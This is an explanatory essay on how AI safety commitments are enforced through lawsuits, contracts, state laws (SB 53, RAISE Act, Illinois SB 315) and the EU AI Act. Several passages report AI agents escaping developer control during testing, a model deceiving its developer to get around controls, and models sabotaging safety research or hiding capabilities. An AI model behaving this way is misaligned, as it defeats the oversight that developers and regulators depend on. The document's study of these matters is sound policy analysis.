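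Both attorneys general had indicated they would enforce the terms. In its November 2025 update, Not For Private Gain quoted Delaware's Kathleen Jennings saying her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". A coalition that included the Economic Security Project later asked California's Rob Bonta to evaluate whether the nonprofit's governance and its record under the agreement provided enough independent oversight.

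On 16 November 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued both OpenAI's nonprofit and its business. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

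The complaint's first page cites laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. California can win under either without proving that OpenAI broke the 2025 agreement, and the unfair competition law provides for civil penalties, which the agreement does not. The agreement also entitled the Attorney General to quarterly meetings and timely information about OpenAI's operations. His office still turned to subpoenas, and says it received little more than public material and redacted messages.

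California has its own reasons to be lenient with OpenAI. The first promise in the agreement is to keep the company's headquarters in the state. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that this investment helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued OpenAI despite these interests, but a future attorney general might decide not to.

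### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it about $38 million in its early years, and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued, arguing that its leaders had broken a founding promise to run it as a nonprofit for the public's benefit. He claimed that they had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves, and that Microsoft had helped. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a stated public purpose, and the recipient must use it for that purpose.

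No single signed document set out the terms of Musk's gift, so he relied heavily on emails and public statements. When the judge refused him an early injunction in March 2025, she thought it debatable whether these had created a contract or a trust. OpenAI's lawyers said there had never been a binding agreement to remain purely a nonprofit, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*.

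The trial didn't settle whether founding promises have legal force, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late. It reached that verdict on 18 May 2026 after about two hours, and the judge adopted it and dismissed the case. International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* reports that the cut-off dates ran from August 2021 to August 2022, depending on the claim, and that the jury found that any harm to Musk occurred before them. Musk called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal. OpenAI's structure remains in place.

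The time limit is a particular problem for promises about a company's mission, because a company can abandon its mission gradually. OpenAI created a for-profit arm in 2019, then took larger investments and restructured in 2025. A donor who waits until the change is unmistakable may be too late to challenge the early steps. Regular compliance certificates would help too, since each false one could support a new claim. An attorney general has longer to sue than a donor. California law allows ten years for many claims over the misuse of charitable assets.

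### A customer that wanted fewer restrictions

A buyer can use a contract to remove a company's safety restrictions as well as to secure them. In July 2025 Anthropic signed an agreement with the US Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human involvement. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Officials then pressed Anthropic to drop both restrictions.

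The department argued that the law and elected leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the military operates. It also said it had no plans for either use. Anthropic answered that current models were too unreliable to operate weapons without human control, and that existing law let agencies buy large amounts of personal data, which AI could combine into detailed profiles. The department had a reasonable point about democratic control, since few people would want every arms manufacturer to write its own rules of war. But a limit of "any lawful use" protects people only as well as the law does, and surveillance law dates from before AI could easily analyse everyone's data.

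Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That label is meant for suppliers whose products an adversary could use to spy on or sabotage military systems. It put far more than the $200 million at risk, because military contractors would have to stop using Claude in their work for the department.

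Anthropic sued in two courts in March because the department had relied on two different statutes. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She found that the government had probably violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. On 8 April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. The court gave more weight to the military's control over its AI supply during an armed conflict than to the financial harm to one company.

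Both rulings were preliminary, and neither decided whether Anthropic's restrictions were enforceable as contract terms. Lin accepted that the department could stop using Claude and choose another supplier. The restrictions let Anthropic refuse to take part in the two uses, but they couldn't stop the department from buying AI elsewhere. Seven months after the break, Amodei signed the White House Accord with the same president.

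### What OpenAI agreed with the department

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department on the evening of 27 February. According to the extracts it published, the department may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI added a clause that bars intentional surveillance of Americans, including with commercially purchased data.

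The weapons clause adds little to the rules that already bind the department. If those rules don't require human control over a particular weapon, neither does the clause. OpenAI responds that the contract refers to the laws and policies in force when the parties signed it, so loosening them later wouldn't change the contract's terms. That helps if the department openly changes a policy, but less if it interprets the existing one more permissively. The surveillance clause goes further, although the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument.

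Only OpenAI could hold the department to these terms, and it would first have to find out about uses that may be classified. Its technical controls may therefore matter more than the terms. OpenAI kept the right to run its own safeguards, offered the models only through the cloud and arranged for staff with security clearances to stay involved. These controls let it block some uses without going to court. But the government can end most of its contracts at any time, so OpenAI's bargaining power depends on how easily another company could replace it.

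Civilian agencies might also demand fewer restrictions. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, published a draft clause for AI suppliers. It would have given the government a licence to use their systems for any lawful purpose and barred those systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. A filter against questions about biological weapons might count as such a policy. If a statute required the filter, the supplier could argue that removing it would be unlawful, so a legally required safeguard can survive an "any lawful use" clause that would override a voluntary one.

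The government could use the same buying power to require safeguards. For example, an agency could refuse to buy any model that an outside evaluator hadn't tested for 30 days before release. Since large developers want federal contracts, this could influence their behaviour without a new statute.

### Agreements with the foreign-investment committee

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. It can allow a risky deal if the parties sign a mitigation agreement, for instance to keep sensitive data in the country or pay for an outside monitor. By law, these agreements must be effective and possible to verify, monitor, and enforce. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, applied the same test to the White House Accord. The parties have a strong reason to sign a mitigation agreement, because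 the president can block the deal or undo it after it closes.

The committee can also impose penalties. T-Mobile, whose largest shareholder is German, signed an agreement in 2018 as part of its merger with Sprint. In 2020 and 2021 it failed to prevent unauthorised access to some sensitive data and didn't report all of it promptly. In 2024 the committee announced a $60 million penalty, its largest up to then but less than seven hours of T-Mobile's revenue. Later that year the Treasury raised the maximum penalty for breaking a new agreement to the greatest of $5 million, the value of the transaction, or an amount based on the value of the offender's stake.

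In 2022 TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, offered to store Americans' data with the US company Oracle, let Oracle inspect the software and give the US government power to shut the service down. The government rejected the offer, partly because it didn't think anyone could reliably verify compliance. It said the software had about two billion lines of code, which Oracle would need roughly three years to review, and ByteDance kept changing the code. Congress then passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or see it banned, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

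AI developers could run into the same problem. An evaluator that can shut down a model still has to know when to do so, and the model may change faster than anyone can examine it. A CFIUS mitigation agreement might deal with the theft of model weights by a foreign investor, but it would be a poor way to require general safety testing, because CFIUS can act only on risks that arise from the foreign investment. The agreements are also normally confidential, so the public can't easily learn from them.

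### Conditions on investment, computing power and insurance

Microsoft's 2019 investment in OpenAI came with an unusual limit meant to protect the nonprofit's mission. Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's technology didn't extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it. Microsoft had a reason to dispute any such decision, because it could lose access to valuable technology. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and they extended some of Microsoft's rights to models developed after it. In April 2026 they revised the deal again so that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on OpenAI's technical progress. The public, which the original limit was supposed to serve, had no say in these changes.

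In April 2024, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. The US government worried that advanced chips and models might reach China through G42, so the investment came with a binding agreement on security, export controls and responsible use of AI, developed in consultation with the US and Emirati governments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said Microsoft could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London. Microsoft therefore has a way to enforce the agreement, but as a shareholder it also profits if G42 grows.

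Insurance with safety conditions is newer and covers smaller risks. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, links cover for AI agents to an audit against its own standard. An insurer can price and pay for the loss when an agent gives a customer the wrong refund, but not the losses from an epidemic that a model helped cause. This cover therefore gives developers little reason to prevent such an epidemic.

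### The Bangladesh Accord

Other industries have more experience turning safety pledges into contracts. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Auditors for Western clothing brands had visited factories in the building, but their audits covered working conditions, not structural safety. Workers had seen cracks in the walls the day before, but managers ordered them back inside.

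Unions had drafted a binding safety agreement before the collapse. PVH, which owns Calvin Klein, signed a version in 2012 on the condition that three other brands joined, but only one did. Within weeks of the collapse, dozens of brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined. Walmart and Gap refused, and Gap objected in particular to the legal liability.

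The Accord was a five-year contract, and each brand owed duties that an outsider could check:

| Part | What the Accord required |
|---|---|
| Inspection | Independent engineers inspected the brands' supplier factories and published the results. |
| Repair | Each brand had to make its suppliers fix the problems by set deadlines. |
| Money | Brands had to agree prices and terms that made repairs affordable, and pay up to $500,000 a year each towards the programme. |
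| Pressure | If a factory refused to repair, brands had to stop buying from it. |
| Workers | Workers could refuse to enter a building they reasonably believed was unsafe. |
| Disputes | A committee with equal numbers from brands and unions considered complaints first. Either side could then go to binding arbitration, and courts in the brand's home country could enforce the award. |

The brands didn't own the factories. Their leverage came from their orders, and the contract obliged them to use it.

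In 2016 the two union federations brought arbitration cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. They alleged that the brands had neither made suppliers complete repairs on time nor helped make the repairs affordable. The brands argued that the arbitrators couldn't hear the cases because the committee had never properly decided them. The arbitrators rejected that argument in September 2017. If they had accepted it, brands could have blocked every claim by deadlocking the committee.

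Both cases settled before a final award. The first ended in December 2017 on confidential terms. In January 2018 the second brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, with $2 million for safety repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 for a union fund for supply chain workers. The repair money averages a modest $13,000 or so per factory. The arbitrators kept the brands' names secret, so neither faced much public embarrassment.

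The Accord covered about 1,600 factories and more than two million workers. Its first inspections found over 80,000 hazards, including locked exits, faulty wiring and overloaded floors, and some buildings had to close until engineers considered them safe. By the end of the five years, factories had fixed about 85% of those hazards, but most factories had missed their original deadlines, and some of the most expensive work, such as fire alarms and structural repairs, remained unfinished.

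It is hard to say how much of this the arbitration clause achieved. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies set up the separate Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no comparable right to take a brand to arbitration. It reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by the end of 2018. The two programmes covered different factories and counted repairs differently, so the percentages don't show which worked better. Both used independent inspections and cut off factories that refused to make repairs, which may explain much of their progress. The arbitration clause mattered most when a brand stopped cooperating.

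Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government opposed a long extension of the Accord, and a legal fight almost forced it out of the country. In 2020 a new national body, which included factory owners, took over the inspections. Brands and unions signed a new international agreement in 2021, again with binding arbitration, and later extended the programme to Pakistan.

### What the Accord had that AI lacks

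AI developers could copy many of the Accord's terms, including published inspections, fixed deadlines and binding arbitration, but the conditions that made the contract work would be harder to reproduce.

| Condition | Garment factories | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organised counterparty | Unions represented people at risk and could pay for lawyers | The people at risk are nearly everyone, and no body represents them all |
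| Agreed standard | Engineers knew how to test a floor or a fire door | Experts disagree about which results show that a model is safe |
| Outside leverage | Brands could take their orders elsewhere | A few developers supply models that many customers want |
| Time to repair | Engineers could find a hazard and close the building | Weights can't be recalled after a thief or the public has copied them |
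| Effect on competition | Brands shared safety costs but still competed on clothes | Developers want to agree on pace, which is part of how they compete |

The missing counterparty is the hardest part to replace. The union federations had paid staff, contacts inside factories and members who could die if a brand broke its promise. They also had a reason to keep pushing after news coverage faded. An individual citizen has almost no reason to spend years enforcing an AI contract, even though everyone would benefit. A university or public-interest group could do it, but its donors might lose interest, and it would need information that only the developer has.

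An attorney general comes closest, since OpenAI had to bargain with two of them, but most developers aren't charities and don't need an attorney general's approval. AI company employees are another possibility, because they understand the models, would notice a skipped test, and are hard for developers to replace in a fiercely competitive hiring market. An employees' association could sign a contract with a developer that protected members who refused to work on a model that had missed a required test. If the company punished them, the association could take it to arbitration. But employees often own shares, so they have a financial reason to want the model released, whereas garment workers' only comparable stake in keeping an unsafe factory open was their wages. An AI contract would therefore also need a counterparty that doesn't profit from the model, such as an insurer or a public body.

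## State laws that hold companies to their own policies

AI contracts usually lack an enforcer, but a legislature can create one without deciding how dangerous a model is allowed to be. California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety policy. The company chooses most of what the policy promises, and the state can penalise it for having no policy, breaking the policy or lying about it.

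California has regulated online privacy in a similar way since 2004. Operators of commercial websites that collect Californians' personal data must post a privacy policy and comply with it, but they decide much of what it allows. Many write policies so broad that they would be hard to break.

Holding companies to their own policies suits a legislature that doesn't know which safety tests work, because the legislature can make each company choose tests and stick to them. It also avoids a problem with consumer and securities law, because an attorney general who sues a company for violating its framework doesn't have to show that the promise mattered to customers, that investors relied on it or that anyone was hurt.

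The weakness of the three states' laws is that they don't give anyone the power to approve or reject an AI developer's framework. Britain adopted a stricter version of the technique for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator writes its own safety case, but the platform can't operate until the regulator accepts it.

### What SB 53 requires

California's SB 53 applies in full only to developers that pass both a computing threshold of 10^26 operations and a revenue threshold of $500 million. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, counts fine-tuning and other later training towards the computing total, so a company can't stay under the limit by training a model in stages. The revenue threshold leaves a bigger gap, because a start-up that had raised $5 billion from investors but sold almost nothing could train an equally powerful model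 without publishing a framework. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update these definitions.

A framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten matters. These include its capability thresholds, safeguards, use of outside assessors, security for unreleased weights, and how it decides whether safeguards are adequate before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house. The law sets no minimum for any of them. A company could set a threshold so high that no model would reach it for years, and it might satisfy the requirement on outside assessors by saying that it rarely uses them.

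With each new or substantially modified model, a large developer must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how outsiders were involved. Smaller frontier developers publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses. Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. As far as those concerns allow, they must describe what kind of information they removed and why. They must also keep the unredacted versions for five years.

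A model that a company uses only in-house doesn't need a transparency report. Instead, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from in-house use. They do this every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they set.

Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow and covers four kinds. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The other two kinds are harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic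 risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

A thief could therefore copy the weights of the world's most capable model, and the developer might not have to report it until someone was hurt. Without injuries or catastrophic damage, an attack like the one on Hugging Face would be reportable only if the agents had also deceived their developer in the way the law describes.

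### Who can sue under SB 53

Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which depends on severity and can't exceed $1 million per violation. The penalty clause doesn't require proof that the company knew it was breaking its framework. Good faith is a defence only to the charge of making a false statement, and only if the statement was also reasonable.

The clause also doesn't provide for a court order requiring a company to follow its framework. To stop a release, the attorney general would probably need to use another law, such as the Unfair Competition Law. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, so the attorney general could use both laws.

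Only the whistleblower provisions of SB 53 expressly let private individuals sue. A frontier developer may not silence or punish a "covered employee" who tells the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company about a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a punishment such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A judge can order temporary protection, which stays in force during an appeal, and can order the company to pay a successful employee's legal fees.

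SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices a skipped biological test while working on something else isn't covered. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a breach of SB 53, but it may not protect them for reporting a danger that breaks no law.

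Other members of the public have no clear right to sue. New York and Illinois state that their laws create no private right of action. SB 53 has no such clause. California courts have sometimes let people who lost money use the Unfair Competition Law to enforce a statute that gave them no right to sue. A customer who lost money because a developer violated its framework might try this, but a court could decide that the legislature meant to leave enforcement to the Attorney General.

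### How a company can lawfully weaken its policy

Suppose a company's framework forbids the release of any model that helps novices complete more than 10% of the steps in a biological weapons test, and its new model scores 15%. Releasing the model would break the law, but the company could raise its limit to 20% on Monday and release the model on Tuesday. It would have 30 days from the change to publish the new framework and a justification.

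The justification doesn't have to persuade anyone, or even be about safety. "Our competitors have released similar models" would probably be enough. In the meantime, the company couldn't claim that it was still following the old limit, because that would be a false statement. Its transparency report, due by the time of release, might also reveal the change early.

The Attorney General could argue that a company must comply with the framework it has published, so an unpublished change has no effect. This argument has some support, because the duties to publish a framework and to "comply with" it appear in the same sentence. But the 30-day clause weakens it, since the clause seems to assume that a company can change its framework before publishing the change. A legislature could settle the question by adding that a weaker rule cannot take effect until 30 days after publication and does not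 apply to models the company has already tested.

Anthropic and OpenAI keep their stricter promises in separate documents, which the duty to follow a framework doesn't cover. Lying about those promises may still be illegal, because SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. A company that said in a blog post that it was following its voluntary policy, knowing it wasn't, could face the same $1 million penalty.

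In February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for almost two months, it gave California no power to stop Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. There is a case for letting companies weaken their frameworks. If the law made every promise permanent, a sensible company would promise very little, and a company that had chosen a useless test would be stuck with it. The legislature also presented SB 53 mainly as a transparency law, and by that standard it has worked if the public finds out about a weaker policy and can object.

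### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The same month, in an early public allegation under SB 53, the Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards in its Preparedness Framework. According to Fortune (2026), these safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

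OpenAI said it believed it had complied with the law. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and cited the safety report released with the model, which limited the safeguards to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. The Midas Project replied that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

OpenAI's clarification could raise the legal question of whether it materially changed the framework's meaning. If it did, SB 53 required OpenAI to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days, and a passage in a safety report might not be enough. OpenAI had nothing more to publish if the clarification only explained what the framework already meant.

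The case would depend largely on how a court treats ambiguity. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project, but an unclear penal law in favour of the defendant, which would favour OpenAI. A framework resembles both, because the company writes it and the state penalises a breach. SB 53 doesn't settle which approach applies. Companies would have a reason to write clearly under the contract approach and vaguely under the penal-law approach.

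If OpenAI lost, its good faith might reduce the penalty but wouldn't excuse the breach. Fortune suggests that penalties could run into millions of dollars, depending partly on how long the breach lasted. For penalties that large, a court would have to find more than one violation, and SB 53 doesn't specify whether releasing a model without a required safeguard is a single violation or a new one every day.

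Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 requires little more than a voluntary plan and honesty about it. He is right that the requirements are light, but they can still be hard to enforce when the plan is unclear.

The Attorney General's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but it wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The first page of its November complaint over the Hugging Face attack cites laws other than SB 53. Those laws let the state ask for changes to OpenAI's practices, which SB 53's penalty clause doesn't allow. A ruling under them might not explain how courts should read an ambiguous framework.

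A similar complaint would be harder to bring today, because OpenAI has since written a separate framework for California's law. A critic would first have to show that the broken promise was in that document.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was tougher than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed them in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes brought the Act close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3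 million for each later one.

The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies much of SB 53 word for word, but it requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" the same ten matters. That gives the state a better argument against an evasive framework. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days in SB 53. The 72 hours begin once they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so they can't gain time by putting off a formal finding.

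The biggest difference is a new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Large developers pay for the office, and it can write rules to implement the Act. It may also consider further reporting requirements, such as more information after an incident. This lets New York close reporting gaps without a new statute. But the Act describes these extra powers in terms of disclosure, so a court would probably not let the office set its own limit on dangerous capabilities.

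From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement covers only the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and the Act gives the office no power to refuse a company because its models are dangerous, so the requirement does not work as a licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a year.

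The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections and no audit requirement. Earlier drafts had both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York will get faster incident reports than California, but it gives less protection to the employees most likely to notice a hidden incident.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois went further in July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to such state laws. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first of the three laws to require an annual audit by an independent third party.

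The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as enacted, requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from January 2028. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" with the duties on frameworks and transparency, and explains any material departure from them. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have enough authority. The company must give the auditor unredacted versions of its published documents, but it can restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read them on its premises.

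One of these duties is to comply with the framework, so an auditor should notice a skipped test. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, the auditor would also have to decide whether the framework required the missing safeguards. The public would then have an independent reading of the ambiguous text, though possibly months after the release.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Attorney General, who enforces the Act, also gets the redacted copy. Any version the Attorney General requests may still have permitted redactions, and seeing the redacted material may require a subpoena.

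Illinois prohibits retaliation against covered employees in almost the same words as California but omits California's provisions on court orders, lawyers' fees and the burden of proof. The Illinois Act creates no private right of action, so a dismissed employee would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act.

| Law | Main duty | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
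| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 15 days, make no false safety statements | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Don't silence or punish covered employees who report dangers | The employee | No fixed sum; court orders and lawyers' fees | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents within 72 hours, make no false safety statements | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 2027 |
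| New York RAISE Act | File a disclosure statement | Department of Financial Services | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid charges | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | File a disclosure statement | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid charges | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 2027 |
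| Illinois SB 315 | Publish and follow a framework, hire an auditor every year | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | None for developers; auditors may apply for state designation | Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors must register before they sell covered audits | Government Operations Agency | Removal from the register, referral to the Attorney General | January 2029 |

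In all three states, the million-dollar penalties apply only to large developers. Federal law could also displace some or all of these rules.

### California's two laws on auditors

California signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. Under SB 813, the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in AI risks. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending an auditor or ending its designation, for example over a conflict of interest or a misleading report. Under the signed text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, no developer has to hire one of these auditors to release a model.

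AB 1405's requirements are compulsory, but they apply to auditors. From January 2029, anyone selling a covered AI audit must register with the same agency, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405*. In SB 813, a "covered AI audit" is a check on the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. Members of the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct. Licensed accountants can avoid some of the requirements because they already have their own regulator.

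California will regulate auditors but will not require audits. Illinois will require them, though it will not keep a register of auditors. The two approaches could work well together, because a developer could meet the Illinois requirement by hiring a California-designated auditor that also meets Illinois's own conditions. However, the first Illinois audits are due a year before registration becomes compulsory in California, and California's designation criteria may be only just ready by then.

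### Certification in return for liability protection

Under all of these laws, the developer writes its own standard. Dean Ball's 2025 proposal for private governance would instead have licensed private certifiers each write and publish their own safety and security standards. A developer that followed its certifier's standards and submitted to audits would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of its model, unless it had committed serious misconduct, such as acting recklessly.

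Ball's proposal has some advantages over SB 53. A developer couldn't lower its certifier's standard when a model failed to meet it. Certifiers could pay enough to hire technical experts, and they could update a standard faster than a legislature can amend a statute. Developers would also know in advance what they had to do, whereas a jury in a negligence case decides after the harm what was reasonable.

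The main objection is that certifiers would compete for clients by being lenient. Every certificate would bring the same legal protection, so a developer would have little reason to choose a strict certifier over a lenient one. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities and could take their business elsewhere, and many securities with top ratings later collapsed. The problem could be worse in AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a certifier could lose a large share of its income if one left.

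Ball relies on the government to prevent this by revoking the licence of a negligent certifier. Its clients would then need a new certifier to keep their protection, so they would have some reason to avoid one with a poor reputation. But the government has to spot a lax certifier before a disaster, which takes much of the expertise that private certifiers were supposed to provide. If the government misses one, victims may be unable to sue a developer because a careless certifier had approved it. A minimum standard set by the government would reduce this danger, though someone would have to decide what it should be.

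SB 813 started out much closer to Ball's proposal. The March 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model or application certified by a private body that the Attorney General had designated, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). By January 2026 the bill proposed a new state commission on AI standards and safety, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The signed law has neither the immunity nor the commission. It keeps the idea of publicly designated private bodies, but in a lawsuit over harm, an audit that followed one of the law's standards is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

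Without immunity, developers have much less reason to volunteer. But they also have less reason to look for a lenient auditor, because a jury can give a strict audit more weight than a lax one, and the victim's lawyers can point out how easy the test was. With immunity, a certificate from a lenient auditor would have been as valuable as one from a strict auditor.

An audit can also help the victim if it found problems that the developer ignored. Under SB 813 alone, a developer that doubts its safeguards might therefore prefer not to commission one. Illinois will require large developers to commission audits starting in 2028. Other governments may follow, since DLA Piper (2026) reports that Virginia has ordered a study of independent verification and that a federal discussion draft would require large developers to hire federally licensed auditors.

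## Regulators with power over the model: the EU and proposed US federal law

Even with the Illinois audits, a developer can comply with the state laws by following a weak safety policy. A regulator with its own standards can tell the developer that its safeguards aren't good enough. If the regulator also has power over the model, it can keep the model off the market until the safeguards improve, which matters more than a fine when the model could do enormous damage in the meantime. The European Union (EU) has given both powers to the European Commission, its executive. As of early December 2026, the US Congress was considering several bills that would create similar powers but had passed none of them.

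### EU duties for the most capable models

The AI Act sets two levels of duty for providers of general-purpose models. As Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains, every provider must keep technical documentation, tell businesses that build on the model what it can and can't do, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the model, including with organised attempts to make it misbehave. They must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from cyberattacks. These extra duties also apply to models released under an open licence.

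The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it. The Act doesn't state how much risk is acceptable, so the duty to reduce risk is a broad standard. But a public body applies that standard, whereas a company's management applies the standards in its own policy.

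The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so until then the duties may apply to only some of a developer's models.

The duties may also apply to models that never go on sale. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. The Act's preamble exempts some models that a company uses only for internal processes, but says models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. A developer might dispute that the duties cover a model it never releases, because the Act's binding articles apply to companies that place a model on the EU market.

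### The code of practice and what signing it changes

The Act's duties are short and general, so the Commission had independent experts write a code of practice that spells them out. The code was published on 10 July 2025 and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and closely resembles a frontier safety policy. A signatory writes a framework and defines the levels of risk it will accept. It sends the framework and a report on each new model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A signatory normally has five days to report a theft of model weights, whereas California requires a report only if someone is hurt.

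OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the companies that signed the code. In the summer of 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The best-known Chinese developers weren't among the original signatories.

Meta is still bound by the Act even though it refused to sign the code. Signatories can show that they comply by following the code, while other providers have to show it in another adequate way. xAI has to do this for transparency and copyright. The Commission has said that companies outside the code can expect more questions, and it may count a signatory's commitments in its favour when it sets a fine. Breaking the code isn't an offence in itself, but a signatory that ignored it would lose its easiest proof of compliance. A signatory can also leave the code, but the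 Act still applies to it as long as it sells models in the EU.

OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework for both California's law and the EU code. California can penalise OpenAI for not following the framework, but the AI Office can also object that the framework is inadequate.

### What the Commission can order

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 3 August 2026). The Act arranges these powers roughly in escalating steps.

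| Power | When the Commission can use it |
|---|---|
| Demand documents and information | To check whether a provider complies |
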